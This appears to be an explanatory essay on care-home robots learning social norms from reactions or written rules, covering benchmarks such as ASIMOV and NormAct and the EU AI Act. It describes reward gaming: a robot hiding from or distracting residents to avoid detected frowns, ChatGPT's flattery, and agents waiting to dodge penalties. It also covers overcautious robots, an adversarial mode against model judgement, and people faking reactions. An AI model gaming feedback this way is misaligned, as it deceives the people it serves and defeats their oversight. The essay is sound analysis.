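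The delays in the simulation were also short. A robot that chose an action every second would have to look back about 19 steps to find the cause of a typical reaction at the coffee machine.

### Silence and fading reactions

When nobody reacts, the robot may be behaving well or nobody may be watching, so how much the lack of reaction implies depends on how closely people are watching. Cui and colleagues note that some researchers use "implicit feedback" to mean what people imply by giving no explicit feedback.

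With the invented detector, silence from someone watching the robot divides the odds of a breach by 9.5. If there is only a 30% chance that she is watching, silence divides the odds by about 1.35. Ten silent trips would then divide the odds by 20, but only if her attention varied independently from trip to trip. If she watches the news at that hour every day, ten silent trips provide no more evidence than one.

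The robot could count silence only when the person is looking at it. This would fit Cui and colleagues' formal definition of learning from reactions, in which the agent's situation includes anything that affects how likely a person is to react. But people can watch and disapprove without showing it. Some residents are too polite to frown at a robot, and Parkinson's disease, which is common in care homes, can make the face less expressive.

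Reactions can also fade while the norm stays the same. In the tea-carrying example, if residents frown at 60% of interruptions, the short route averages 4 − 0.6 × 5 = 1 point, the same as going round. Below that rate, the short route scores better. If residents frowned at 80% of interruptions when the robot arrived but have since given up complaining and frown at only 50%, the short route now averages 1.5 points. The robot therefore interrupts them more often, which may well discourage them further.

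To check whether the norm still applies, the robot can watch how residents react when a visitor walks between two of them who are talking. If they frown at the visitor, the norm probably still applies and they have just stopped correcting the robot. If they don't frown, the norm may have lapsed, or they may be making allowances for a guest. Residents may also hold people and robots to different standards, in which case their reaction to the visitor is weak evidence of what they expect from the robot.

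### Learning by offending

A robot that learns only from reactions to its own behaviour has to break a norm before it can learn it. With the invented detector, it needs three alarms to pass the 97% threshold, so it would have to break each norm at least three times. In a home with 20 unwritten norms, that means at least 60 violations. Some violations, such as entering a bedroom while a nurse is washing a resident, would be unacceptable even once.

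A robot that watched how people react to one another would spare the residents some of this. However, the language models in *NormGym* made little use of other agents' mistakes. Also, the more seriously people take a norm, the less often the robot will see anyone break it, and better models can't change that. It might go months without seeing anyone walk in on a resident who is being washed.

For such norms, the robot can learn from what people avoid. If nurses always knock and wait, even when they are in a hurry, they are probably following a norm. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner found most of the norms in a simulated community this way, but it also inferred about two false norms for every real one. False norms are acceptable if they only make the robot knock on a few storeroom doors, but they matter more if they stop it from entering a room where someone has fallen.

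The robot could also start out cautious, treating anything that might be forbidden as forbidden. Such a robot rarely offends anyone, but it learns little about what it is allowed to do. Its designers could decide which mistakes it may make and learn from, such as standing a little too close, and which it must never make.

### Pleasing, distracting and avoiding people

If the robot loses points for every frown it detects, it can avoid losing them either by following the norm or by detecting fewer frowns. The table continues the tea-carrying example with invented frown rates. The robot earns 4 points for a successful trip by the short route and 1 for a successful trip by the long one, and it loses 5 points for each frown it detects.

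| What the robot does | Chance that it detects a frown | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts through in full view | 80% | 0 |
| Goes round | 0% | 1 |
| Cuts through while playing a cheerful tune | 40% | 2 |
| Cuts through while the residents are looking at the television | 16% | 3.2 |
| Cuts through with its camera pointed at the floor | 0% | 4 |

All three tricks score higher than following the norm. A learning algorithm that tries variations and keeps the higher-scoring ones could find them by chance, without the robot having any concept of deceit.

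Researchers have seen milder versions of the problem. Some agents in *NormGym* avoided penalties mainly by waiting, and the museum guide Lindsey could earn more reward by prolonging a tour than by holding visitors' attention. Cui and colleagues report that Zadok and colleagues steered an agent towards behaviour that a model predicted would make people smile, which helped the agent explore. The project shows that designers can make smiles a target, but it doesn't show that the agent pursued them at the expense of a norm.

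None of these agents learned to distract people or hide from them. The argument for expecting such behaviour is an analogy with chatbots. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had probably weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

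The analogy is imperfect. OpenAI could draw on ratings from a huge number of users, while a single robot might see a few frowns a day and would take much longer to discover a trick that works. A fleet of robots that pooled their data would discover one faster. People may also find it harder to withhold a smile than a thumbs-up, which would make smiles easier to manipulate.

The best protection is to treat reactions as evidence about a norm and to penalise the breach itself. Suppose the robot is 96% sure that it should not pass between people who are talking. If cutting through gains 4 points and breaking the norm loses 5, cutting through is worth 4 − 0.96 × 5 = −0.8 points, whether or not anyone is watching, so pointing the camera at the floor no longer helps. Cui and colleagues set out a formal problem with the same structure.

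This protection works only if the robot interprets the evidence correctly. If it plays music on its rounds and its model doesn't include the effect of music on people's mood, it will take their smiles as evidence that nobody minds being interrupted. The right norm also has to be among the candidates the robot considers.

### Bystanders who mislead the robot

People can exploit a robot that learns from facial expressions by faking them. A resident who wants the robot to herself could scowl whenever it approaches her neighbour, and a grandson could wince whenever it passes the piano because he is bored. With the hypothetical detector, three convincing fakes would be enough to change the robot's behaviour if it treated them as independent evidence.

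The experiments described so far did not test whether people would do this. The closest is the simulation by Vinitsky and colleagues, in which agents also sanctioned rivals for their own gain.

The robot could limit each person's influence by counting only one frown per person towards any norm. The grandson would then need two other people to help him. However, the robot would have to recognise individuals, which means storing information about their faces or bodies. In a small home, the limit would also slow down learning from sincere reactions, because only three or four people might ever see the robot in a given room.

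Such a limit doesn't help when the whole group is sincere but unkind. If most residents shun one woman and frown when the robot brings her tea, the robot may correctly infer that the group enforces a norm against serving her. It should bring her the tea anyway, and its designers or the staff have to make sure it does.

### Unequal errors

A detector that works well on average can work poorly for particular groups. In this invented example, the figures from the first calculation apply to most residents, but the software reads a smaller group less accurately.

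| | Most residents | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches detected | 90% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 15% |
| Share of alarms that are right | 27% | 8% |
| Alarms needed to reach 97% | 3 | 6 |
| Breaches needed, on average, for that many alarms | 3.3 | 10 |

With a pause threshold of 17%, the robot should pause for a frown from most residents but ignore one from the smaller group. This minimises the harm from errors given the software's accuracy, but the robot then does less for the people whose faces it already reads worst. If it applied the threshold without adjusting for the group, it would keep pausing for them needlessly. Either way, it would learn the norms of the people whose faces it reads best, and could miss a custom that mattered mainly to the smaller group.

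Researchers have not yet measured such gaps well in robots that learn norms, but autistic and non-autistic adults pose expressions differently, which suggests that a gap might appear between these groups. Cui and colleagues propose training the reaction mapping on the people who will use it, partly to protect underserved groups from bias in the original data. In a care home, this would mean recording each resident's reactions to behaviour that she has separately judged to be good or bad. Residents with advanced dementia, whose reactions are among the hardest to read, may be unable to give those judgements.

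### Constant filming

The robot has to film people continuously to catch the briefest expressions. It will also film visitors, staff and residents who don't understand what the camera is for. It could analyse the video on board and delete it at once, but then nobody could later check whether it reads some people worse than others. Switching the camera off in bedrooms and bathrooms would protect people's privacy where they need it most, but the robot could no longer learn from reactions there.

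### The EU AI Act

European law also limits what a robot may infer from the images. The AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect in February 2025, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview still lists the practice as prohibited. The July 2026 amendments left the ban's wording unchanged, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

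*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* distinguish between detecting an expression and interpreting it. Software recognises emotion if it concludes from a frown that an employee is angry, but not if it only detects the frown. The Commission interprets "emotion" broadly and warns companies not to avoid the workplace ban on emotion recognition by calling an emotion an attitude. A reaction mapping that scores a nurse's frown as disapproval could therefore fall under the ban even if it never names an emotion. Detecting pain or fatigue does not count as emotion recognition, because the Act treats them as physical states.

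According to the European Commission, the ban stops a call centre from tracking its employees' anger but not its customers'. A care home is a workplace for its nurses but not for its residents, so by analogy the robot could probably interpret residents' expressions but not those of the nurse frowning from across the room. Her frown may be better evidence of a shared norm. The robot would also have to tell staff from residents before it analysed anyone's face.

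"Workplace" covers shops and museums too, and the ban protects volunteers and contractors as well as employees. Educational institutions may not use emotion recognition to infer students' interest or attention. A museum could therefore use a guide like Lindsey to measure visitors' engagement, but a school could not use it on pupils.

The safety exception covers only threats to life and health, and the European Commission says organisations may not use data collected under it for any other purpose. A robot allowed to read alarm on a nurse's face to avoid hurting someone could not use the same data to learn more polite behaviour. The Act does not apply to systems that researchers develop and use solely for scientific research, so many university experiments can continue, subject to data-protection law.

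Since 2 August 2026, organisations that use emotion recognition outside the ban have had to tell the people exposed to it that it is operating. They don't have to explain why they use it, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, and fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The AI Act also classifies emotion recognition as high-risk, and the stricter requirements for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027.

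It is right to tell residents that the robot reads their faces, but those who know may hide or exaggerate their annoyance. To avoid influencing participants' reactions in this way, Cui and colleagues did not tell them how the recordings would be used.

The amended Act also makes it easier to look for unequal errors. Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as health information, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias.

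A robot could avoid much of this by responding only to simple gestures, since it can detect a raised palm without inferring an emotion. People who want to instruct a robot mostly use their hands, as the study with the virtual waiter showed. But such a robot would learn nothing from a resident who only winces or silently puts up with the interruption.

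## Rules written in advance

A care home could avoid much of the guesswork about what a frown means by giving the robot its norms before it starts work. Designers can write a norm as a limit in the software that controls the wheels, as a formula with conditions and priorities, or as a sentence that a language model has to follow. The norm against passing between two people who are talking works differently in each form.

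### Hard limits in the controller

The controller is the software that turns a planned route into wheel speeds. A typical hard limit at this level is that the robot must always be able to stop before it touches anyone. If it travels at speed v, takes t seconds to respond and slows down at a rate a, it needs a gap of at least

gap = v × t + v² / 2a + margin

The care-home robot travels at 0.8 metres per second, responds in 0.2 seconds and needs 0.4 metres to brake, so its deceleration a is 0.8 metres per second squared. With a margin of 0.1 metres, it must stay 0.66 metres from anyone who is standing still. Suppose the two residents are 1.5 metres apart and the robot is half a metre wide, which leaves half a metre on each side. The controller slows the robot to about 0.65 metres per second and lets it pass between them. The residents are safe, but the robot still interrupts their conversation.

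The designers could instead require the robot to stay at least one metre from people at any speed. This would keep it out of the gap, but it would also stop it from handing anyone a cup. And if the residents sat three metres apart, the robot could still pass between them as they talked, 1.25 metres from each. The pedestrians on the university campus were responding to how people faced each other, which a distance limit doesn't account for.

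Hard limits come mostly from standards about injury. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) names ISO 10218-1, which covers the hazards of industrial robots, and ISO/TS 15066, which covers how much force a robot may use when it works alongside people. *CALM* (2026), a study of when people stop an approaching humanoid robot, notes that such standards do not define socially acceptable distances in public or service settings. In that study, people stopped the same robot at different distances depending on how it held its arms.

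### Formal norms

A formula can include the condition that a distance limit leaves out:

always: (talking(x, y) and not urgent) → not between(robot, x, y)

In words, whenever x and y are talking and the robot's errand is not urgent, the robot must not be between them. Engineers often write such rules in linear temporal logic, which adds terms like "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) describes systems that use this logic, or a purpose-built rule language, to monitor a robot and block any action that would break a rule.

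Blocking an action does not complete the task, so the care-home robot would stand short of the gap with the tea until a planner found it another route. The formula also depends on software that decides from camera images whether "talking" is true. If that software misses 10% of conversations, a robot that obeys the formula perfectly will still interrupt those conversations whenever its route leads through them.

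When norms conflict, designers can set the robot's priorities by weighting the norms or by ranking them. On the scale that Malle and colleagues use, passing between people who are talking might have a strength of −0.4, delivering tea +0.3 and delivering urgent medication +0.9. If the only way to a resident leads through a conversation, the total is −0.1 for tea, so the robot waits, and +0.5 for medication, so it goes through. Ranking the norms by strength gives the same results. But if the medication route leads through three conversations, the weights add up to −0.3 and the robot waits, while a robot that ranks its norms still goes through.

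Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround" illustrates this difference. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) uses it to introduce the problem of conflicting rules. Asimov's Three Laws require a robot not to harm people, to obey orders unless that would harm someone, and to protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two. On Mercury, a robot called Speedy goes to fetch fuel from a pool, senses danger there and runs in circles around it. Under a strict ranking, it would have fetched the fuel, because obedience comes before self-protection. In the story, however, the laws act like forces of varying strength, and Speedy circles where they balance. A care-home robot bringing tea to one of the two talkers could get stuck in the same way, staying at the distance where its reason to deliver the cup and its reason to keep away cancel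 out.

Strict ranking has its own problem. If avoiding any risk of harm always came first, the robot could never carry hot tea.

### Rules in plain language

Sermanet and colleagues recall that in 2009 roboticists thought it impossible to build Asimov's laws into a robot, because the laws were in English and nobody knew how to translate them into code. Engineers can now put such laws, in English, into a language model's instructions. The model may plan the robot's actions or serve as a separate checker that can veto them.

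In the care home, the planner would receive a camera image, the task of delivering the tea and the rule "Do not pass between two people who are talking." If it still proposed the short route, a checker with the same rule could reject it. Sermanet and colleagues' checker also gave a reason, cited the rule and suggested a fix, which here might be to go behind the chairs. This kind of veto is more useful than the formula's because it gives the planner something to try next.

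*LEASH* (2026) combines the two roles by adding a written policy and three checks, or "gates", to a robot's planner. When the planner requests permission during a test, it always receives the same reply, which grants permission but does not override any gate. This makes sense for physical dangers, since permission does not make a lit candle any safer. It would suit manners less well, since going between the two residents no longer breaks the norm if they wave the robot through.

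### How researchers generated robot constitutions

A robot constitution is a list of plain-language rules that engineers place before each request to a model. Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted rules that came from concrete situations instead of a few general laws. They generated the rules in four steps.

1. They took still images from videos of robots and people doing everyday tasks. The model Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed a worrying addition to each scene, such as a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator drew it in.

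2. Gemini invented several contexts for the new image, and good, neutral and bad instructions for each context. Using the chainsaw to cut off a table leg might be right for a demolition robot but not for a butler clearing the table.

3. Gemini wrote rules that would prevent the bad instructions. One result was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being."

4. The researchers combined the rules into constitutions. The most successful method went through a long list and added a rule only if the constitution did not already cover it and it raised no ethical conflict.

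They also had a model amend the rules. It generated a case in which following a rule would be a mistake, rewrote the rule to allow for that case, and repeated the process. Asimov's First Law, for example, could stop a robot surgeon from making a life-saving cut, so the amended version requires the robot to minimise harm.

Some of the generated rules concern manners and require the robot to speak politely, respect people's privacy and move slowly and predictably near them. A checker with these rules would still have to decide whether passing between two people who are talking is impolite.

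### What the ASIMOV scores measure

The same project produced the ASIMOV benchmark, a set of questions about whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation. The questions come from the altered images, reports of injuries treated in American hospitals, ethical dilemmas, and science fiction. People labelled 1,140 of the 2,273 instructions in the validation set.

To score a constitution, the researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Pro whether each instruction violated it, and counted how often the answer matched the human judgement. The score measures agreement about written instructions, not how a robot behaved. They then repeated the test in an "adversary" mode, telling the model to swap good and bad but still follow its constitution.

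| Rules given to the model | Length in characters | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Three Laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 generated rules | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same 32, amended five times | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

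The best average, 84.3%, is almost 26 points above the score without a constitution, but most of that gap comes from the adversary mode. In normal mode the gap is only about four points, and that comparison is uneven because the model without a constitution was asked whether the instruction was undesirable, a question that Sermanet and colleagues consider more ambiguous.

A constitution consisting only of the words "Do no harm" scored 86.3% in normal mode, 1.4 points below the longest one. With about a thousand human labels, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that very short constitutions may score well mostly because of what the model already knew. Long constitutions helped much more when the model's judgement had been corrupted, as it might be if somebody hacked the robot. A care-home robot that interrupts conversations has a different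 problem, since nobody has corrupted its judgement.

Amending raised the average for the 32 generated rules by 12 points but lowered the average for Asimov's laws by more than seven.

### Later versions of ASIMOV

ASIMOV-2.0, which Jindal and colleagues released in September 2025, includes a more direct test of whether models can follow a stated rule. Each of its 164 test cases pairs an image with a limit on the robot's body or work. For example, the robot may lift up to 10 kilograms with one arm, must use both arms for 10 to 20 kilograms, and cannot lift anything heavier. The model must point to the objects the robot may handle, and it fails if any point lands on a forbidden object.

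Leading models broke the rules in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Their instructions included the rules, but the models had to judge from an image how heavy, hot or fragile each object was. The models were also worse at recognising dangers in video than in text. On written scenarios, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. On videos, GPT-5 scored 40 points lower and Opus 4.1 27 points lower.

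Jindal and colleagues then used 200 further examples to train a robotics model to list every object in the image, mark whether each one satisfied the rule, and only then answer. With additional reinforcement learning, it broke the rules less often than any of the other models. A care-home robot could use a similar checklist for manners, listing everyone in the room and what they are doing before it chooses a route.

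The newest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests models that direct a robot through a whole task. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, it covers four abilities: refusing tasks that break operating limits, stopping the robot in an emergency, not attempting tasks the robot is unlikely to manage, and asking for help when instructions are unclear. Parada (2026) announced it in July 2026, together with a new family of robot models, in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*.

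One of these models, Gemini Robotics ER 2, stops a humanoid when someone is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*). In a care-home lounge, the robot might have to wait until the residents go to bed. A language model also enforces such a rule less dependably than a controller does. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes stopping for people, in the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5, as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The model card for ER 2 (Google DeepMind, 2026, *Gemini Robotics ER 2*) bars safety-critical uses in settings such as healthcare.

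All three versions deal mainly with physical harm. A model could do well on them and still walk through every conversation in the building.

### NormAct: following norms that nobody mentions

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests manners more directly. It uses 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of 11 everyday tasks, such as waiting in a queue, avoiding an interruption, staying out of a private room and washing a used dish. In every scene, the robot can reach its goal either by following a norm or by breaking it. For example, it can cross a road at the crossing or walk straight over.

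GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro acted as planners. Each received a first-person image, a copy with the objects labelled, a goal and a list of possible actions, and returned a complete plan. The researchers scored each plan separately for reaching the goal and for following the norm. Breaking the norm at any step counted as a breach, even if the final state complied with it. For four of the tasks, GPT-4o-mini judged what the robot would say. A human checker agreed with the automatic scoring on 238 of 240 sampled plans.

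Without any mention of norms, the planners reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%, and did both in 20.3%. The most common result, in 779 of 1,650 trials, was a plan that reached the goal but broke the norm.

The researchers then repeated every scene with a hint. Naming a broad category, such as traffic rules, raised norm compliance to 43.9%. Stating the specific rule raised it to 63.8%, and the planners then achieved the goal while following the norm in 50.6% of trials. The effect was largest for norms that the planners had almost never followed unprompted. Compliance rose from 0.7% to 71.3% for staying out of private rooms, and from 0% to 42.7% for washing dishes.

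Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro three further kinds of help. The first was a human-written description of the relevant objects and people, which mentioned no norm and suggested no action. The second was five general norms that software retrieved from NormBank, a collection of about 150,000 entries. The third was a hint from NormPredictor, a small model the researchers had trained to suggest from the image which norm might apply.

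| Help given to Gemini 3 Pro | Reached the goal | Followed the norm | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Category of norm | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| Specific rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |
| Description of the scene | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| Five retrieved norms | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| NormPredictor's hint | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |

### Knowing a rule and noticing that it applies

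The scene description improved norm compliance almost as much as the rule itself, although it contained no rule. Gemini must already have known many of the norms but failed to connect them with what was in the image. In the care home, a model might correctly say, if asked, that it is rude to walk between two people who are talking, but still plan a route between them to deliver tea.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that finding the relevant evidence in a scene is harder than knowing general norms. The result for scene descriptions supports this, but the people who wrote the descriptions had already picked out some of that evidence. A planner given the description "two residents are facing each other and talking, and the shortest route runs between them" does not have to work out which details of the lounge matter. The comparison with retrieved norms is weaker evidence, because nobody separately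 checked whether the five norms were relevant to the scene, and irrelevant norms would not have helped the planner.

NormPredictor identified the right norm in 67.3% of scenes, which suggests that software can sometimes notice which norm applies. When the researchers hid the image from NormPredictor and showed it only the goal, Gemini's norm compliance fell from 50.2% to 36.7%. Gemini then met both the goal and the norm in 15.8% of scenes, fewer than with no hint.

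Planners sometimes failed even when they noticed the norm. Across the three planners, missing the norm caused failure in 47.3% of trials without hints and 12.5% with the specific rule. But failures from sacrificing the norm to the goal, or the goal to the norm, rose from 6.8% to 21.9% of trials. With the scene description, Gemini kept the norm but failed the task in about 17% of scenes, as a care-home robot would if it avoided interrupting anyone but never delivered the tea.

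Even when given the specific rule, the planners broke the norm in more than a third of trials. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, did much better with a stated norm in *NormGym*, but that test used a small grid and did not require the model to recognise ownership or a conversation from an image.

*NormAct* measures how well a planner applies norms, not how it learns them. The scenes are short and artificial, and the planner commits to its whole plan at the start, so people cannot influence it partway through with non-verbal feedback such as a frown.

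### Gaps, vague words and conflicts

Every rule leaves out cases its authors did not foresee. "Do not pass between two people who are talking" does not cover a resident on a video call, or a robot that parks in front of the television. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* points out a related weakness in systems that block dangerous actions, which work well against obviously hazardous commands but struggle when the command is harmless and the danger develops during the task. Similarly, "Bring her the tea" is a harmless command, but the robot may interrupt a conversation if two people start talking across its path while it is on its way.

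Designers can add amendments to close the gaps, but this makes the rules harder for people to check. Sermanet and colleagues recommend that people review a constitution carefully before anyone uses it. Their best-scoring one has nearly 300,000 characters, or roughly 50,000 words, which would take a care-home manager more than three hours to read. They also found that after ten rounds of amendment, the rules became wordier and more general, and began to resemble each other.

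General rules depend on words that someone has to interpret. In a live demonstration, a checker refused to let a person cut a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. It also rejected cutting an egg, on the grounds that an egg is a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues call the banana a failure of common sense but treat the egg as a moral question on which people disagree. The word "talking" is also hard to interpret, since two residents who exchange a remark every ten minutes during a film may or may not be having a conversation.

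Rules that are sensible separately can also conflict. One of the generated constitutions tells the robot to obtain consent before performing any action. If the robot took this literally, it would have to interrupt the two residents to ask if it could pass. Sermanet and colleagues tried to avoid conflicts when merging rules, but leave a method for finding and resolving the rest to future work.

### Local rules and standards for humanoids

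The right rule depends on the site. For example, Sermanet and colleagues note that a factory may need robots to freeze whenever people are around, while a hospital needs them to keep working near people. One generated rule told the robot not to touch door handles without adult supervision, which would make most robots useless, but a healthcare provider might want that rule. The researchers therefore advocate constitutions that people edit for each place. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots after deployment, similarly criticises ASIMOV-Agentic because it tests a model's behaviour but does not settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

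Industry standards could supply a common starting point, but hardly any cover manners. *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (2026) describes the safety concepts in current standards as narrow and focused on hardware, and recommends that future frameworks include psychological and social dimensions.

A working group has started on standards for how humanoid robots interact with people. HRI4Humanoids' *Towards Standards for Human-Robot Interaction for Humanoid Robots* surveys experts to help develop shared terms and technical specifications. It covers seven kinds of behaviour: distance, touch, gaze, pointing, body movement (including facial expressions), sound and timing. The work is at an early stage, and the group is still asking experts whether they agree with the existing definition of a humanoid, "a robot with body, head, and limbs, looking and moving like a human".

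Agreeing on what to measure will probably be easier than agreeing on the right numbers, because the right distance varies with the person, the situation and the culture, as *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) also notes. A standard could still define how to measure the distance between a robot and a seated person, and let each care home choose the number.

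*Data Standards for Humanoid Robotics* (2026) proposes standards of this more modest kind. They would specify how to record gaze, gestures, distance, turn-taking, people's feedback, the timing of each, and any privacy-sensitive signals. Two care homes could then compare what happened when their robots interrupted a conversation, even if the homes had different rules about interrupting.

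## Arguments for learning norms from reactions and for writing them down

The manager of a care home could let a new robot learn the home's manners from frowns and raised palms, or could write them out before it arrives. The argument for learning has four premises:

1. Many norms are local, and nobody has written them down.
2. People's reactions reveal these norms.
3. An agent can infer the norms from reactions reliably enough.
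4. People can tolerate the mistakes it makes while learning.

If all four are true, a robot that learns will eventually follow norms that a robot with only written rules would keep breaking.

### The case for learning

In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell argue that written rules always leave something out, comparing an AI agent's instructions to a contract. Nobody can write a contract that covers everything that might happen, so people fill the gaps with the norms and laws around them. These norms and laws have gaps too, because someone has to interpret a general rule in each case. An agent with an incomplete goal may also sacrifice whatever the goal omits, as the tea-carrying robot did when it interrupted a conversation to save three seconds. In a recorded talk, *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) likewise argued that static documents such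 as constitutions are not enough.

This shows that every list of rules has gaps, but a robot could fill them by asking a nurse instead of reading faces. Many local norms are also easy to write down once somebody asks for them. In a study by Malle and colleagues, people typed out norms for a library or a beach. If the home has 20 unwritten norms, the manager might write down 15 in an afternoon. The rest would be norms that people notice only when somebody breaks them. The list would also miss any norms that arise later, and Wynn and colleagues point out that norms can emerge and shift within a single episode of repeated interaction. The premise is therefore true of some of the home's norms, but probably a minority.

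Reactions are also an incomplete guide to norms. Residents may all think it rude to turn up the television while someone is on the phone, yet say nothing when the oldest of them does it. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that people can believe in a norm that their visible behavior doesn't reflect, so asking them can uncover norms that watching them would miss. But a manager can ask only about things she has thought of. Reactions can alert her to other norms, although they are better at revealing that a norm exists than what it is. She would probably not think to ask whether the robot may park where a resident who recently died used to sit, but she could see from a few pained looks that something was wrong.

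The premise about reliable inference is the weakest. Even with perfect signals in *NormGym*, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded less than half as often when it had to infer the norm as when it was told the norm. Wynn and colleagues found that agents with only a memory of past interactions largely failed to follow a hidden norm, even when they ran on a leading model. Adding a separate component for inferring norms helped considerably, but the improvement varied with the model and the type of norm.

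Supporters of learning can reply that people solved most of the same *NormGym* problems, so the evidence was sufficient and the models used it badly. Better models may use it well. How reliable an inference must be also depends on what the robot does with it. A guess that is right half the time may be good enough for giving two residents more room, but not for refusing to serve someone.

People forgive many of the mistakes new staff make in their first week, and a robot that stands slightly too close while it is learning does little harm, but some breaches are unacceptable even once. Robots in different homes could share what they learn, so that each home has to put up with fewer mistakes. This works best for norms that most homes have in common, but designers could have written those down in advance. The norms that best justify learning are those that exist in only one home, and there the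 residents have to put up with all the mistakes themselves.

### The case for written rules

People can inspect written rules before the robot uses them, and can contest them. The rules apply from the first day and do not change depending on who is in the room. These advantages hold for a speed limit in the robot's controller, but less clearly for a rule written as a sentence that a model has to interpret.

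A manager can read a rule such as "Do not pass between two people who are talking", but can't tell from it whether the model will follow it or fall back on its default behavior. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models that controlled a simulated household robot. In one part, a family celebrates Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year, and the robot receives the household's rules in advance. The researchers reversed the rules in 11 episodes, for example so that the robot had to serve children before elders. Under the original rules, seven models had passed these episodes 57 times out of 77. In 56 of those 57 cases, the same model also passed under the reversed rule.

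A model that can apply a written rule can therefore usually apply its opposite, which suggests that it follows the text. But this check excluded the 20 cases that the models had already failed. The six strongest models passed between 77% and 87% of all 100 Seollal episodes. The manager could not tell from the rules which cases her robot would get wrong, so she would also have to test it in her own lounge.

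Written norms still keep most of their advantage on a robot's first day, because the robot has the rule before it meets anyone. It still has to detect when the rule applies, and the planners in *NormAct* often failed to follow a rule even when the researchers had given it to them explicitly.

A rule is easier to contest when it is written down, because people can argue about its wording. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell explain why this matters more as groups grow. Small bands of foragers settle what is acceptable through discussion, mockery and criticism. Larger groups are more varied and disagree more, which creates a "demand for law", a need for a recognised body to settle unclear cases. People will support its decisions only if it has qualities such as clarity, stability and neutrality. Such a body can also change one norm without disrupting the rest of the system, as legislatures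 did when they made seatbelts compulsory. The theory behind teaching AI to read disapproval therefore also explains why a home with 60 residents and three shifts of staff would want some of its norms in writing.

Even if a resident wins an argument about a rule's wording, the model might apply the rule in a way that disadvantages her. She could contest that too if the robot recorded which rule it had used and how it had interpreted the situation. For example, she could point out that the people it had classed as "talking" were watching a film.

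A written rule stays the same whoever is present, but people may still be able to mislead the robot about the facts the rule depends on. For example, a resident who can't change the rule "Do not take other people's cups" can still tell the robot that somebody else's cup is hers.

These difficulties are not a reason to prefer learning, because a robot that has learned not to interrupt conversations also has to recognise a conversation. It can make the same mistakes of interpretation as a robot with a written rule, and it may also have learned the wrong norm.

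### Disapproval of helping an outsider

Suppose six residents play cards in the lounge every afternoon, and a man from the other wing has started to sit nearby. Each time the robot brings him the tea he asks for, all six players frown, although serving him doesn't affect them. If they aren't copying each other, their frowns are excellent evidence of a norm in the lounge against serving people from the other wing. Improving the robot's ability to learn norms would then make its behaviour worse, because it would stop bringing him tea, whereas a robot that read faces badly might miss the norm and keep serving him.

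Something similar could happen among machines. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) warns that when AI agents learn norms from each other's approval and disapproval, the norms may become entrenched and exclude agents that don't conform.

With the rule "Serve any resident who asks", the robot would bring the man his tea. But rules can exclude people too. A manager tired of complaints could write "In this lounge, serve only residents of this wing." The man's daughter could at least read that rule and object to it. If the robot had learned from people's reactions to exclude him, she might only notice that it never seemed to pass his chair.

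Supporters of learning can answer with a distinction that Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell take from Adam Smith, between being blamed and deserving blame. A moral person in Smith's sense tries to avoid deserving it. The frowns show that the players will blame the robot for serving the man, but whether it deserves the blame depends on standards from outside the card table. The essay's example is the US constitution, which lets a religious group shun members who dress immodestly, but not abuse children or break federal anti-discrimination laws.

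The robot could try to learn the wider standards from nurses and visiting families, but if they also disapproved of the man, their reactions would only confirm the exclusion.

### When the most expressive person is not the one affected

Suppose the robot finds a walking frame in the middle of the floor and parks it against the wall. A visitor who had nearly tripped over the frame smiles broadly. The frame's owner now can't get up without help, but her face is hard to read because she has Parkinson's disease.

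A simple model of what the robot sees is

visible reaction = expressiveness × effect on the person

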